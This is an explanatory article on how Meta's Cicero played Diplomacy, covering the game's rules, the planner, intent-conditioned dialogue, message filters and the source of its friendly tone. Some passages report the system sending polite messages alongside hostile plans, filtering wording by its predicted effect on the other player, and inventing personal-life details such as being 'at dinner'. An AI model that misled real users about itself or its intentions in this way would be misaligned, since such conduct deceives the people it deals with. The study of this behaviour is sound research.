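# How Meta's Cicero persuaded people and built alliances in Diplomacy without emotion

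## What is Diplomacy, and what did Cicero achieve in it?

Cicero is an artificial intelligence system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight for control of Europe. Researchers at Meta built it and entered it in an online league of human players in 2022, where it finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described the system and its results in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, which the journal Science published online on 22 November 2022. Cicero negotiated with the other players in ordinary English messages, many of them friendly, though nobody has shown that it felt anything when it sent them.

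Computers had already beaten leading human players at chess, Go and poker, games in which talking to the opponent has no value. In Diplomacy, the rules mean that a player who persuades nobody rarely gets far.

### The rules

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. The board shows Europe before the First World War, divided into 75 regions of land and sea. The seven players represent Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet. Capturing a centre therefore allows a player to add a unit, while losing one forces the player to disband a unit. Russia starts with four centres and the other countries with three each. The remaining twelve are neutral and are soon captured, after which players can gain centres only by taking them from each other. A player who holds 18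 centres wins outright.

Each game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn, and both begin with negotiation. Players talk privately, two at a time, about anything they like, including this turn's moves, a longer alliance, a third player's plans, or whom to trust. Then everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. The game uses no dice. Agreements are not binding, so players can break promises without penalty.

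A simple example shows why players talk to each other. France has an army in Belgium and wants Holland, a supply centre occupied by a German army. All units have equal strength, so if France attacks alone, the result is a tie and both armies stay where they are. But if England has a fleet in the North Sea, next to Holland, it can order that fleet to support the French attack. A support order adds one unit's strength to another unit's move or defence, even if the other unit belongs to a different player. The attack then has a strength of two against one, so the French army enters Holland and the German army must retreat.

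The support must match the move exactly. If the English player misunderstands the plan and orders the fleet to support the French army in holding Belgium, the order adds nothing to an attack on Holland. Germany could also use an army in Kiel to support the defence, making it two against two. A German fleet in Denmark could attack the North Sea, which would cancel the English support even if that attack failed.

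England gains no territory from helping, so France has to offer something in return, perhaps a promise to keep its fleets out of the English Channel. England then has to judge what the promise is worth. France also takes a risk, because once its army moves to Holland, Belgium is empty and the English fleet can sail in on the next turn. Players call it a stab when someone attacks a player with whom they have an agreement. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as "a mix of teamwork and betrayal".

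### Why self-play was not enough

The obvious way to build a strong Diplomacy program was self-play, which had worked elsewhere. In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, often millions of times, and needs no human examples. There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work in a game between two sides where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suitable self-play methods approach an equilibrium strategy, which in a balanced game does not lose on average against any opponent.

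The guarantee does not hold in games that involve cooperation, even with more computing power. In the case above, France and England could just as well have agreed that the fleet would attack Holland and the army would support it. Either plan works if both players follow it, but if each supports the other's attack, nobody attacks. Programs that train only with each other will settle on some conventions for such choices, but nothing steers them towards the ones people use. For example, programs that learned to communicate by talking only to each other would almost certainly not arrive at English.

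*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed how large the effect is even in "no-press" Diplomacy, where players can't send messages and can signal only through their moves. The team trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play. DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player variant, France against Austria, and averaged 87% of the score, or 78% after a correction to reduce the influence of chance. This variant has the same map and movement rules as the full game, and an enormous number of possible orders each turn, so the size of the game was evidently not the obstacle.

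The results were different with seven players, where an even share of the score is one seventh, or 14.3%. One copy of DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had started from human games, scored 11.0%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Each program did badly when outnumbered by the other, though DORA played well alongside copies of itself. The most telling comparison used no human data. When the researchers trained DORA a second time from a different random start, a single copy from either run scored only 3% to 8% among six copies from the other. The two runs had apparently learned different conventions.

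*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then reports a tournament against human opponents. Sixty-two people took part in 200 games without talk, each with six people and one program. DORA's average score over 50 games was 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, which is indistinguishable from an even share among seven players. It ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Two versions of a sister program, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third. Diplodocus learned by nearly the same procedure, except that its planning penalized departures from the way people play. Taking some account of human play seems to have made most of the difference.

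Poker is a partial exception to this. Self-play without human data has produced programs that beat professionals at six-player poker, even though the two-player guarantee does not hold there. The Cicero team suggests that poker offers few opportunities to cooperate, so incompatible conventions do little harm. Diplomacy offers such opportunities every turn, and the full game adds language. Cicero therefore had to learn from records of human games, and it combined a language model with a planning program that stayed close to human play.

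### The league results

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net, a site where people play Diplomacy. In this "blitz" league, each negotiation period lasted five minutes and a game took less than two hours. Players could not see one another's usernames during a game, and the researchers did not tell them that one of the seven players was a machine. Over about 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game, to 82 different opponents.

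A player who won a league game outright took the whole score. If nobody had won by the end of the game year 1908, the game stopped and the players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of centres each held. For example, if the players held 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares would add up to 238. The player with ten centres would receive 100/238 of the score, or 42%, and the player with five would receive a quarter as much, 10.5%.

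Cicero averaged 25.8%, roughly the share of the player with eight centres in the invented game above. The paper compares this with the human opponents' average of 12.4%, less than half of Cicero's score. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven shares in any game add up to 100% and the other six players therefore had to average 12.4%. The even share of 14.3% is a more natural comparison, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

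Cicero's rank depends on how many games a player must have played to be counted. By average score it came tenth of 83 players, including itself, but six of the nine above it had played only one game, and one good game can produce an average that nobody sustains. The paper therefore bases its headline rank on the 46 who played more than one game. Cicero came fourth among them, which is the source of the published "top 10%" claim. Among the 19 who played five or more, it came second, behind a player who averaged 35% over eleven games.

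Cicero won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants that was part of the league. Each participant could play at most six games, and the organisers ranked players by the average of their best three. This favours people who play often, and only six of the 21 played five or more games. Since the tournament games also count towards the 40 games, the win adds little separate evidence.

Cicero's lead over an even share in its 40 games is unlikely to be luck, but its exact place among the better players is much less certain. The tournament without talk used the same scoring rule, so it allows a rough estimate of the error. Its 50 games left a standard error of about 4 points on the scores of the stronger programs, and a similar spread over 40 games would give about 4.5 points. Cicero's lead is 11.5 points, about two and a half times that. The results are also weak evidence of how Cicero would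 fare against the best players in the world, because the league was open to players of very different strength and 37 of the 82 opponents appeared only once.

The short turns matter at least as much as the number of games. A person has five minutes to hold six conversations, think about the board and enter orders, which leaves less than a minute for each conversation. Cicero ran on a separate machine for each conversation and could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. In this format, players have little time to argue at length, question each other closely or, if they are suspicious neighbours, carefully compare notes. Bakhtin and colleagues expected slower forms of the game to be harder for a system like theirs, because players negotiate in more detail. The league was also anonymous, so people could not easily carry trust or a grudge from one game to the next, as regular opponents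 who know each other do.

The same conditions affect how to interpret the finding that attracted the most attention, that Cicero passed for a person. No message during the 40 games indicated that a player took it for a machine. After one game, a player said in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the other players in the league did not take up the suspicion. Cicero made mistakes that could have given it away, including messages that contradicted its own plans. It seems plausible, as the researchers suspected, that these escaped notice because players were short of time and because people make similar mistakes. The lack of comments is also weaker evidence than players' answers to a direct question would have been, as a player in a hurry may find a message odd and move on. The result supports the modest conclusion that Cicero's messages were good enough not to disrupt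 fast games among people who had no particular reason to look for a machine.

### Feeling, expressing and predicting

Being good with emotions, which a player may seem to need in order to win allies, covers several abilities. If France and England have just taken Holland from Germany, the German player may be angry, which is a felt emotion. The player may also write to France, "I will spend the rest of this game making you pay for that." This expressed emotion can affect the French player whether or not the anger is real. Meanwhile, the French player may be predicting how Germany will react, such as whether it will now throw every unit at Belgium, even if that means losing Munich to someone else. The French player can make this prediction about Germany's anger while calm.

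In ordinary life, people can feel an emotion, express it, or predict it in others without doing all three. Actors express grief they do not feel, and furious people often say nothing. Someone can predict another person's temper well from long acquaintance, or from a record of what other people did in the same position.

DORA's games suggest that predicting how people will react does affect how well a program plays. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three Diplomacy experts to review games from the 2022 tournament without telling them which program had played. One wrote that DORA did not seem to "understand or account for vindictiveness"; as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another found that it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it, and that it annoyed people and did badly as a result. These are judgements, and the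 same experts disagreed sharply about one version of Diplodocus, which one called exceptional and another very weak, but all three were unfavourable about DORA. They faulted it for failing to foresee how people respond to an injury, and none of them suggested that it needed to feel injured itself.

A human negotiator usually feels emotion, expresses it and predicts what the other person will do, all in the same conversation, so it is hard to tell which of these wins over an ally. Cicero can help show which of them are necessary, because it won games through conversation and has no known feelings to draw on.

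## How did Cicero decide what to say?

Cicero's planner first worked out which orders Cicero should give and which orders it should ask the other player to give. Its dialogue model then wrote a message to match those orders, without having to work out a strategy. The dialogue model is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word.

Take the position described earlier, in which France has an army in Belgium, Germany has one in Holland and England has a fleet in the North Sea. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement of the system, gives four steps that lead to a message. If Cicero were playing France, they would run roughly like this:

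1. Cicero predicts what every player will do this turn, using the board and its conversations so far.
2. The planner refines the prediction. It picks Cicero's own orders (the army attacks Holland) and the orders to ask of England (the fleet supports the attack).
3. The dialogue model writes several candidate messages that fit both sets of orders.
4. Filters discard candidates that make no sense, contradict the orders or would probably hurt Cicero's position. One of the remaining messages goes to the English player.

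Any message that Cicero sends or receives can change the prediction, so Cicero repeats the process after each one. When the negotiation period ends, Cicero enters the orders from its latest plan.

Bakhtin and colleagues call the two sets of orders in the second step the "intent" of the message. More exactly, the intent is the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make, on this turn and the next few, if neither wrote anything more. The term refers to moves on the board, not to a state of mind.

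### Predicting the other players

Cicero's predictions start from a model that imitates people. The team trained it on human games to predict players' orders from the board, the recent moves and the conversation. It outputs a policy, which is a probability for each set of orders a player might give. The team calls this one the anchor policy. Because the conversation is an input, a promise changes the prediction. If the English player writes that the fleet will support the attack on Holland, that order becomes more probable, since people who made such promises in past games usually kept them.

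However, a model that only imitates people is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which the imitation model gave a 94% probability to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85% probability to England moving the army to Belgium. The researchers attribute this to the training games, in which people thanked each other for agreements they had really made. The thanks were correlated with the move but did not cause it, and the model could not tell the difference. A program that used this model to choose its own orders could be tricked into giving up territory by a player who thanked it for an agreement it had never made.

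The planner corrected for this with an algorithm called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had introduced for games without conversation. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to act as people usually do. If π is the player's policy and τ is the anchor policy, piKL looks for the π that maximizes

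U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

The first term, u(π), is the player's expected score, given what the others do. KL(π‖τ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities in π depart from those in τ. It is the average of the logarithm of π(a)/τ(a) over all actions a, weighted by π(a). It is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes large when π favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ, the anchor strength, sets how heavily departures from human habit are penalised.

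While the other players' policies stay fixed, the best answer has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Q(a) is the expected score from action a, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The algorithm starts with the probability that people would choose an action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's expected score. If one action's expected score exceeds another's by the anchor strength, the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's is about 2.7 times what it is in the anchor policy.

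An invented example shows what this does to a promise. A neighbour has promised Cicero to withdraw from the border. Judging by similar conversations in human games, the anchor policy gives a probability of 0.8 to withdrawing and 0.2 to attacking. Withdrawing would be worth 0.20 to the neighbour, or 20% of the final score, and attacking would be worth 0.23. With λ = 0.3, the calculation is:

- withdraw: 0.8 × exp(0.20/0.3) ≈ 1.56
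- attack: 0.2 × exp(0.23/0.3) ≈ 0.43

The predicted chance of an attack is 0.43 divided by 1.99, about 22%, so the promise counts for nearly as much as it did in the anchor policy. With λ = 0.01, the same three points of extra score multiply the odds of an attack by exp(3), about 20. This raises the odds from 1:4 to about 5:1, a chance of about 83%. The lower λ is, the more likely the predicted neighbour is to take a small gain instead of doing what people normally do after such a promise.

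Cicero could not determine which kind of neighbour it had, so it drew λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 each time it applied the formula. If the payoffs in the example stayed fixed, the chance of attack would average about 62% across the six values. In their earlier work on Diplomacy without talk, Bakhtin and colleagues suggested thinking of each value as a type of player the planner might be facing. For Cicero, the team also raised all six values in positions where the outcome was very uncertain, because people seemed less sensitive to small differences in payoff in those positions.

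In a real position the payoffs change, because the value of an attack to the neighbour depends on what Cicero does, and the value of Cicero's moves depends on what the neighbour does. The algorithm therefore works in rounds. In each round, it calculates the payoffs from the current predictions, applies the formula and averages the result with those of earlier rounds. Cicero ran 256 rounds for each prediction.

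There is reasonable evidence that piKL predicts people well. Jacob and colleagues found that in Diplomacy without talk, it predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better. They also tested a related search method in chess and Go, where it raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for fairly strong amateur chess players and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. These gains are small, but the same search also won most of its games against the imitation model it started from. None of these games included free conversation, so the results do not show how well the method predicts whether someone will keep a promise.

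Conversations in the full game are private. If Cicero, playing France, agrees with England to attack Holland, it should not predict that Germany will react to a deal Germany has not heard about. Cicero therefore ran piKL separately for itself and each other player, using only the messages between the two of them. In each run, a faster model that ignored conversation supplied the moves of the other five players. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner considered only 35 possible sets of orders per player. A suggestion from another player could still get onto the list. The team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero would evaluate an unexpected move that someone proposed and play it if it was good.

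Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect of this with one position and three possible replies. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England. Both would gain from the truce Cicero has just proposed, which would free England to deal with Russia and France to deal with Italy.

In one version, England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. Cicero pulls its fleet back as agreed and begins to move its armies away from the coast.

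In another version, England refuses: "Sorry, I can't trust that you won't stab me." Cicero then estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it sends its fleet against Edinburgh and leaves its armies on the coast to defend.

England can also try to take advantage of the offer by promising to leave the Channel if Cicero moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rejects that part of the deal because it would leave Cicero too exposed, so Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are. In each of these cases, Cicero does not separately judge whether England is lying. England's messages change the anchor policy, and the payoffs then determine how closely Cicero's prediction follows those messages.

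### Estimating the value of a position

The payoffs come from the value function, a neural network that estimates each player's final score from the board and the latest orders. Human games alone were poor training data for it because they provided only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is weak evidence about any one position in the middle of it.

The team therefore produced more games by self-play. To keep these games from drifting away from human conventions, as DORA's had, the researchers penalized departures from a policy they had learned from human games. They kept that policy fixed throughout training.

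The self-play games contained no messages, since simulating every conversation would have taken far too much computing time. The researchers still needed to account for how talking affects people's moves. Suppose that in some position French players attack Holland half the time and hold Belgium the other half, and that English players support each plan half the time. If they chose independently, the support would match the French move in only half of the games, but people who have talked beforehand will match far more often.

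To preserve this pattern, the team used a joint anchor policy, which gives a probability to each combination of orders by all seven players. It had learned from human games which orders tend to occur together, without access to the conversations that led to them. The value function could then account for players' ability to coordinate, even though it neither read nor wrote messages.

Brown and colleagues tested this in simulated games. Against six programs that imitated people and coordinated their moves, a program using this value function averaged 55% of the score. It averaged 47% with the value function from their earlier method, which treated the players' moves as independent. Against programs that did not coordinate, the new value function did worse, averaging 22% compared with 26% for the earlier one. This is consistent with the new value function having learned about coordination in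 particular. Self-play also helped the complete system. Cicero averaged 32.0% against six imitation programs, but 25.8% with a value function trained only on human games.

Because the value function left out messages, it could not account for Cicero insulting England, although it could account for an attack on England through the orders and the board. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

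### Choosing moves for both players

Once it had a prediction for each of the other six players, Cicero combined them and looked for its own best reply. It chose the orders a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

The first term is the expected score, and the second is a small bonus for orders that a person would probably give after the same conversations. If one set of orders is ten times less likely than another under the anchor policy, its bonus is lower by 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of the final score. Cicero would therefore depart from what its conversations suggested when it expected to gain more than that. It gave human habit much less weight in its own choices than in most of the player types it used to predict others.

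The planner then chose what to ask of the recipient. It made a shortlist of orders that the recipient might plausibly give, and picked the one that was best for Cicero. To make the shortlist, an order had to be at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely order, according to both piKL, which predicted what the recipient would do, and a separate imitation model, which predicted which moves people would talk about at that point in the conversation.

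In the Holland example, suppose that the two models happen to agree on the English player's options:

| English orders (invented figures) | Probability | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the fleet in the North Sea | 50% | 0.18 |
| Support the attack on Holland | 30% | 0.22 |
| Attack Belgium | 15% | 0.15 |
| Support the attack and withdraw another fleet from the Channel | 2% | 0.24 |

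The threshold is 5%, a tenth of the highest probability. Cicero would gain most from the last option, but England is too unlikely to choose it, so the planner drops it. Of the other three, supporting the attack is best for Cicero, so it becomes England's half of the intent.

An order could have a high probability under piKL because people often give it after similar conversations, or because it would benefit the player being asked. Cicero therefore tended to request orders that the other player had some reason to give. It chose what to request before the dialogue model wrote anything.

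The intent also included moves for the next turn or so. To save time, Cicero took these from the imitation model without any planning. When it wrote to an ally about next year's campaign, it was saying what people tend to say in such a position and had not compared that campaign with the alternatives.

### Turning moves into words

The dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training. It started as a general language model trained on text from the internet. The team then trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net, holding back about 20,000 messages for testing.

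The researchers trained the model to predict the words of each human message, given the sender's earlier conversations, the board, the recent orders, the sender's skill rating and the intent. During games, the planner supplied the intent, and the researchers always set the rating to the top fifth of players so that the model would imitate the better ones. According to MetaAI_Official, the model could usually see only a few turns' worth of dialogue.

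In Meta AI's example, if the intent has England supporting a French move into Burgundy, the model might write, "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?" A different intent leads to a different message. Bakhtin and colleagues gave the model three plans for England in the same position and compared the messages it wrote to France. When England planned to land in Belgium with French help, the message was a request for France to support the landing. When England planned to help France take Belgium, it was an offer of support. When England was busy in the north, it was only a question about the plan for Belgium.

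The training messages had no intent labels, so the team had to work out the intents. Labelling each message with the orders that the two players entered at the end of the turn would give the wrong intent if the sender was lying or the players later changed their plans.

In the paper's example of a change of plan, England asks whether France wants the North Sea fleet to support Belgium. France replies that the army in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support it there. The final orders match England's last message but mislabel its first, which was about defending Belgium. A dialogue model trained on such labels might offer to defend Belgium when the plan was to attack Holland.

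The researchers instead trained a second model to predict orders from conversations. To label a message, they cut the conversation off after it and added an invented ending in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders." In human games, people write this when they have agreed on a plan, so the model predicted the orders that would follow if the two players had agreed on the message. For England's first question, it could now return the correct label, in which the French army stays in Belgium and the English fleet supports it.

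To deal with lies, the team used an early version of the dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to complain at the start of the next turn, for example by writing "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the labelling model's training data, so that the model learned to connect messages with the orders they described. It then labelled all the messages for the dialogue model, including dishonest ones. If a person had falsely promised to support an attack, the label would ideally show the support order. The dialogue model thus learned to write messages that matched the moves it received, which matters for Cicero's honesty.

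Brown and colleagues checked the labels against 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The basic labelling model got 77% right. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and removing the most suspicious turns raised it to 97%. The last improvement amounts to only about eight messages in this small test set, but the combined gain of 20 points is substantial.

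The team also tested whether intents improved the messages themselves. Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations, before any filtering:

| Information given to the model | Fits the board | Fits Cicero's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

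Information about the board made the biggest difference to whether a message made sense in the position. Adding the intent mainly helped messages fit the plan, raising the share that did from 83% to 93% (from 105 messages to 117). Both experts co-wrote the paper, but they did not know which version had produced each message. They had deliberately picked interesting situations, so the percentages may not apply to more routine messages.

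Messages from a model with no access to the plan still fitted it 83% of the time, likely in part because many Diplomacy messages do not commit the sender to any move. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) annotated 8,878 messages from human games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and found that 4,412, about half, contained no information about moves.

The intent had little influence on the wording of such messages. The team considered intents that also specified a tone but rejected them, partly because they would have been harder to label and harder for the planner to choose. Cicero therefore learned its greetings, reasons and tone mostly by imitating human players.

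The link between Cicero's intents and its messages was close enough for outside researchers to rely on it. To measure persuasion when they later ran Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues needed to know what each player had planned before talking. They asked the human players to enter their plans, but for Cicero they used the intents it had computed.

### Filtering the messages

The dialogue model made many mistakes. It referred to moves that had never happened, proposed impossible ones and contradicted its own earlier messages. One bad message could lose Cicero an ally. It could also lead to more bad messages, because the model tended to imitate earlier messages in the conversation.

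Cicero's main defence was a set of 16 classifiers, programs that separate sensible messages from nonsensical ones. To train them, the researchers created plausible nonsense by altering real messages. For instance, they swapped one country or region for another, or blanked out half the words and had a weaker model fill the gaps without information about the board. Some classifiers targeted known weak points, such as numbers, negations and explanations beginning with "because".

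If any of the 16 classifiers scored a candidate message above its threshold for nonsense, Cicero discarded the message. This removed 53% of the candidates in the league games. In tests, filtering reduced the median message length by only 7%, so it did not seem to leave Cicero with only bland replies like "ok", even though those are rarely wrong.

Another filter checked whether a message fitted Cicero's planned orders. A model that predicts orders from conversation estimated the probability of Cicero's planned move with and without the message. Cicero discarded the message if it noticeably lowered that probability.

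A test of 1,013 messages contained only 20 mismatches, and this check caught 13 of them (65%). It also threw out 24% of the messages that did fit, well over 200 of them. An expert who reviewed its decisions concluded that most of the discarded messages were not clear contradictions, though many were vague and the dialogue was better without them.

Some contradictions still got through. In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice. It later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". The Italian player, one of the researchers, pointed out that Cicero had suggested the move.

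Simpler rules removed repeated messages, rude language and strings of very short replies. They also blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", that tended to make the model invent facts about its personal life or other games.

The remaining filter, the value filter, was meant to catch messages that were accurate but unwise. Because Cicero always gave the dialogue model the orders it really planned to play, a message could reveal an attack to its victim. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing that you are about to play rock in rock-paper-scissors. To catch such messages, the filter estimated how the recipient would respond to each candidate.

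Cicero took eight candidate messages and added each one in turn to the conversation, as if it had sent it. It then computed a new anchor policy for the recipient, ran piKL again and estimated how well its own planned orders would do against the recipient's new predicted moves. Running piKL again mattered because the anchor policy alone might predict that the recipient would agree to a plainly foolish request. piKL would lower the predicted chance of agreement because it also took the recipient's payoffs into account.

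Suppose, in the Holland example, that Cicero expects a score of 0.22 if England supports the attack and 0.18 if it does not. One wording gives a 60% chance of support and another gives 40%, so the expected scores are 0.204 and 0.196. Cicero applied the filter when the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007, or when the best was at least 1.1 times the worst, so the difference of 0.008 would be just enough. When the filter applied, Cicero dropped the three worst candidates and picked one of the other five at random. The team had set the two thresholds so that the filter would apply in about 15% of cases.

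Cicero selected wording by its predicted effect on a person only in the value filter. The selection was fairly mild, as the best of the eight candidates was no more likely to be sent than the fifth best. The researchers chose this cautious rule to prevent serious blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. The filter predicted only moves on the current turn, not whether a message would please or frighten the recipient. A warmer wording could score higher only if the anchor policy had learned from human games that such wording went with more helpful moves.

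Diplomacy experts compared messages the filter had kept with messages it had dropped, in 127 scenarios where the stakes were high enough for the filter to apply. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, which is better than chance, but they still preferred the dropped message in the other 38% of cases.

### Sending the message and planning again

Cicero also had to decide whom to write to and when. The team trained a separate model on human games to predict whether a player would send another message to a given person during the turn. Cicero would have sent too few messages if it had copied the average player, since the top 5% of players sent almost two and a half times as many per turn.

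The researchers therefore added two rules. In the first two game years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to write to any player its initial plan involved cooperating with, such as through a support order or a joint attack on a third player. In the Holland example, the second rule would prompt Cicero to write to England even if England had said nothing.

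In principle, Cicero recalculated its plan after every message it sent or received, but the league's five-minute turns forced some shortcuts. If every incoming message had restarted the process, Cicero might never have finished writing a reply. The machine handling the conversation with England, for example, therefore started again only when England wrote, so a message to England could miss what Germany had just said. If Cicero sent several messages in a row without receiving any, it reused the same intents.

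Each message matched Cicero's plan when Cicero wrote it, but a separate machine kept updating the orders as the conversations went on. If a late message from Germany made the attack on Holland look unwise, Cicero could drop the attack before the turn ended, even though it had already asked England to support it.

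## Where did Cicero's friendly and emotional language come from?

Cicero's planner chose moves, and its dialogue model expressed them the way human players had in similar conversations. In a test game against one of the researchers, Italy wrote that it would need Austria's help in 1902, and Cicero, playing Austria, answered, "Of course, happy to do that!" The intent behind such a message consisted of orders for armies and fleets. The word "happy" came from the dialogue model, which had learned from people who accept requests that way.

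Bakhtin and colleagues decided against intents that specified a tone, partly because richer intents might have taken the dialogue model too far from its training examples. The planner also had no good basis for choosing a tone, because its value function ignored messages and could not estimate what a compliment or an apology would gain.

A polite message could therefore accompany a hostile plan. In one of the team's examples, England intends to land an army in Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea. The dialogue model's message to Russia includes the question, "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?"

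The team's measurements also suggest that the planned moves determined only a small part of the wording. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word; a perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice between eight equally likely words. On messages from human games, the model's perplexity was 7.94 given the conversation and the board, and 7.70 given the intent as well, a reduction of only 3%. The intent presumably helped the model a great deal with the names of regions but very little with the many ordinary words around them.

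### Learning manners from human games

Meta trained the dialogue model only to give a high probability to the words that a person had actually written, whether those were "thanks" or "Belgium". People thank their allies and complain when attacked, so a model that predicts their messages well has to put thanks and complaints in the right places.

The researchers' search for lies in the training games, described above, depended on the model's ability to predict a reproach from the orders and the conversation. The search improved the intent labels, so the model could evidently do this to some extent, whether or not anything in it resembled being hurt.

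Cicero also picked up habits that the researchers had not planned, including in its use of pronouns. Bakhtin and colleagues found that 75% of the pronouns in the human messages were masculine and only 1% were feminine. Cicero then tended to overuse "he" and "him" for other players, although it had no information about their gender. The researchers warned that this could lead to misgendering.

Meta's team did intervene in other ways, such as always giving the dialogue model a high skill rating. This led Cicero to imitate the manners of stronger players along with their other habits. Strong players may well be friendlier than weak ones, since they need allies, but the team did not publish a comparison of their tone.

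The way Cicero chose words probably also made its style more conventional. At each step, the model picked at random from the smallest group of words whose probabilities added up to 90%. This excluded the least likely words, so Cicero was probably less prone to eccentric outbursts than the people it imitated.

### Friendly opening messages

Imitation produced uneven results at the start of a game because the training games contained players with many styles and the model had no earlier conversation to follow. The team therefore asked Diplomacy experts to write example opening messages. Before the model generated Cicero's first message of a game, the program picked two of these examples at random and inserted them into the conversation history, as if Cicero had already sent them to two other players. The new message then tended to match the style of the examples, while the intent still controlled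 its content.

One of the published examples is a message from Austria to Germany. These parts of it show how strategy and warmth are combined:

| Words in the example | What they contribute |
|---|---|
| "Hey Germany!" | Warmth only |
| "keep Tyr/Boh as DMZs if you are" | Strategy: both players would stay out of Tyrolia and Bohemia, two regions between them |
| "I always like to see Germany doing well" | Warmth only, as it commits Austria to nothing |
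| "if there's ever any way I can help you out" | Mostly warmth, as the offer of help names no move |

The proposal about the two regions takes up only seven of the message's 42 words. In another example, Austria shows more enthusiasm for a definite plan. It tells Turkey that an alliance between them is "extremely underrated" and offers to try to get Rumania or Sevastopol for Turkey that year.

To test the method, the researchers showed people 121 pairs of opening messages, one written with the expert examples and one without, in random order. Participants preferred the message written with the examples in 73% of cases. This is good evidence that the examples improved the openings, but the test did not separate friendliness from clarity or good sense, or measure whether the preferred messages won more allies.

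The effect may have lasted beyond the opening. Because the dialogue model tended to imitate earlier messages, a friendly first message made a friendly second one more likely. The same tendency could make Cicero blunt. In a test game as France, Cicero wrote that it needed Tunis, and the Turkish player replied, "Nope, you gotta let me have it." Cicero answered, "No, I need it."

### Filtering out rudeness and short replies

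The human messages also contained plenty of abuse. The researchers could not rely on a standard program for detecting offensive language, because messages like "Let's attack France" and "Why did you stab me?" are normal in Diplomacy. They started with an existing list of offensive words and added hostile or needlessly rude phrases from the training games. They also gave the dialogue model an aggressive message followed by an unfinished sentence such as "He's such a...", and added the common insults it produced to the list.

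Bakhtin and colleagues report that these filters caught only 3 of about 1,300 unfiltered messages, or 0.2%, from positions in Cicero's games; a table in the same document gives 4 of 1,330. Almost all of the friendliness must therefore have been there before filtering. However, while the model rarely produced offensive language in peaceful conversations, the researchers could easily elicit it with hostile text. Ordinary reproaches passed the filters, so Cicero could still complain about a broken promise.

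A rule against short messages had much more effect, blocking 133 of the 1,330 messages. It blocked any message under 20 characters that was Cicero's first to a player that turn, or that came right after another message that short to the same player in the same turn. The team wanted to stop dull replies from leading to more dull replies. The rule measured only length, so it would have blocked both "Sounds good!" and "ok" as opening messages. Cicero had to add something, such as a question or a plan, which probably made it seem more interested in the other player.

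Cicero also wrote often, partly because of the rules described in the previous section. The rule about writing to everyone in the first two game years covered about a quarter of its turns. In later years, the rule about planned cooperation applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns, though it accounted for less than about 16% of the messages sent in those years. Cicero sent messages under these rules because of the game year or a planned joint move, but a person who receives regular messages may take them as a sign of interest.

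Cicero was also set to favor replying. After another player's message, it stayed silent only if its model of human messaging gave at least a 75% chance that a person would send nothing more. The team tuned this threshold on 59 messages that people had labeled as needing a reply or not, and Cicero's decisions matched their labels in 92% of cases.

### Inventing a personal life

People in online games also chat about things outside the game, such as why they were away, what time zone they are in or what annoys them about the website. The dialogue model learned to write similar remarks, but it had no information about the events behind them. It had learned only that people write sentences like "sorry, I was at dinner" at certain points in a conversation.

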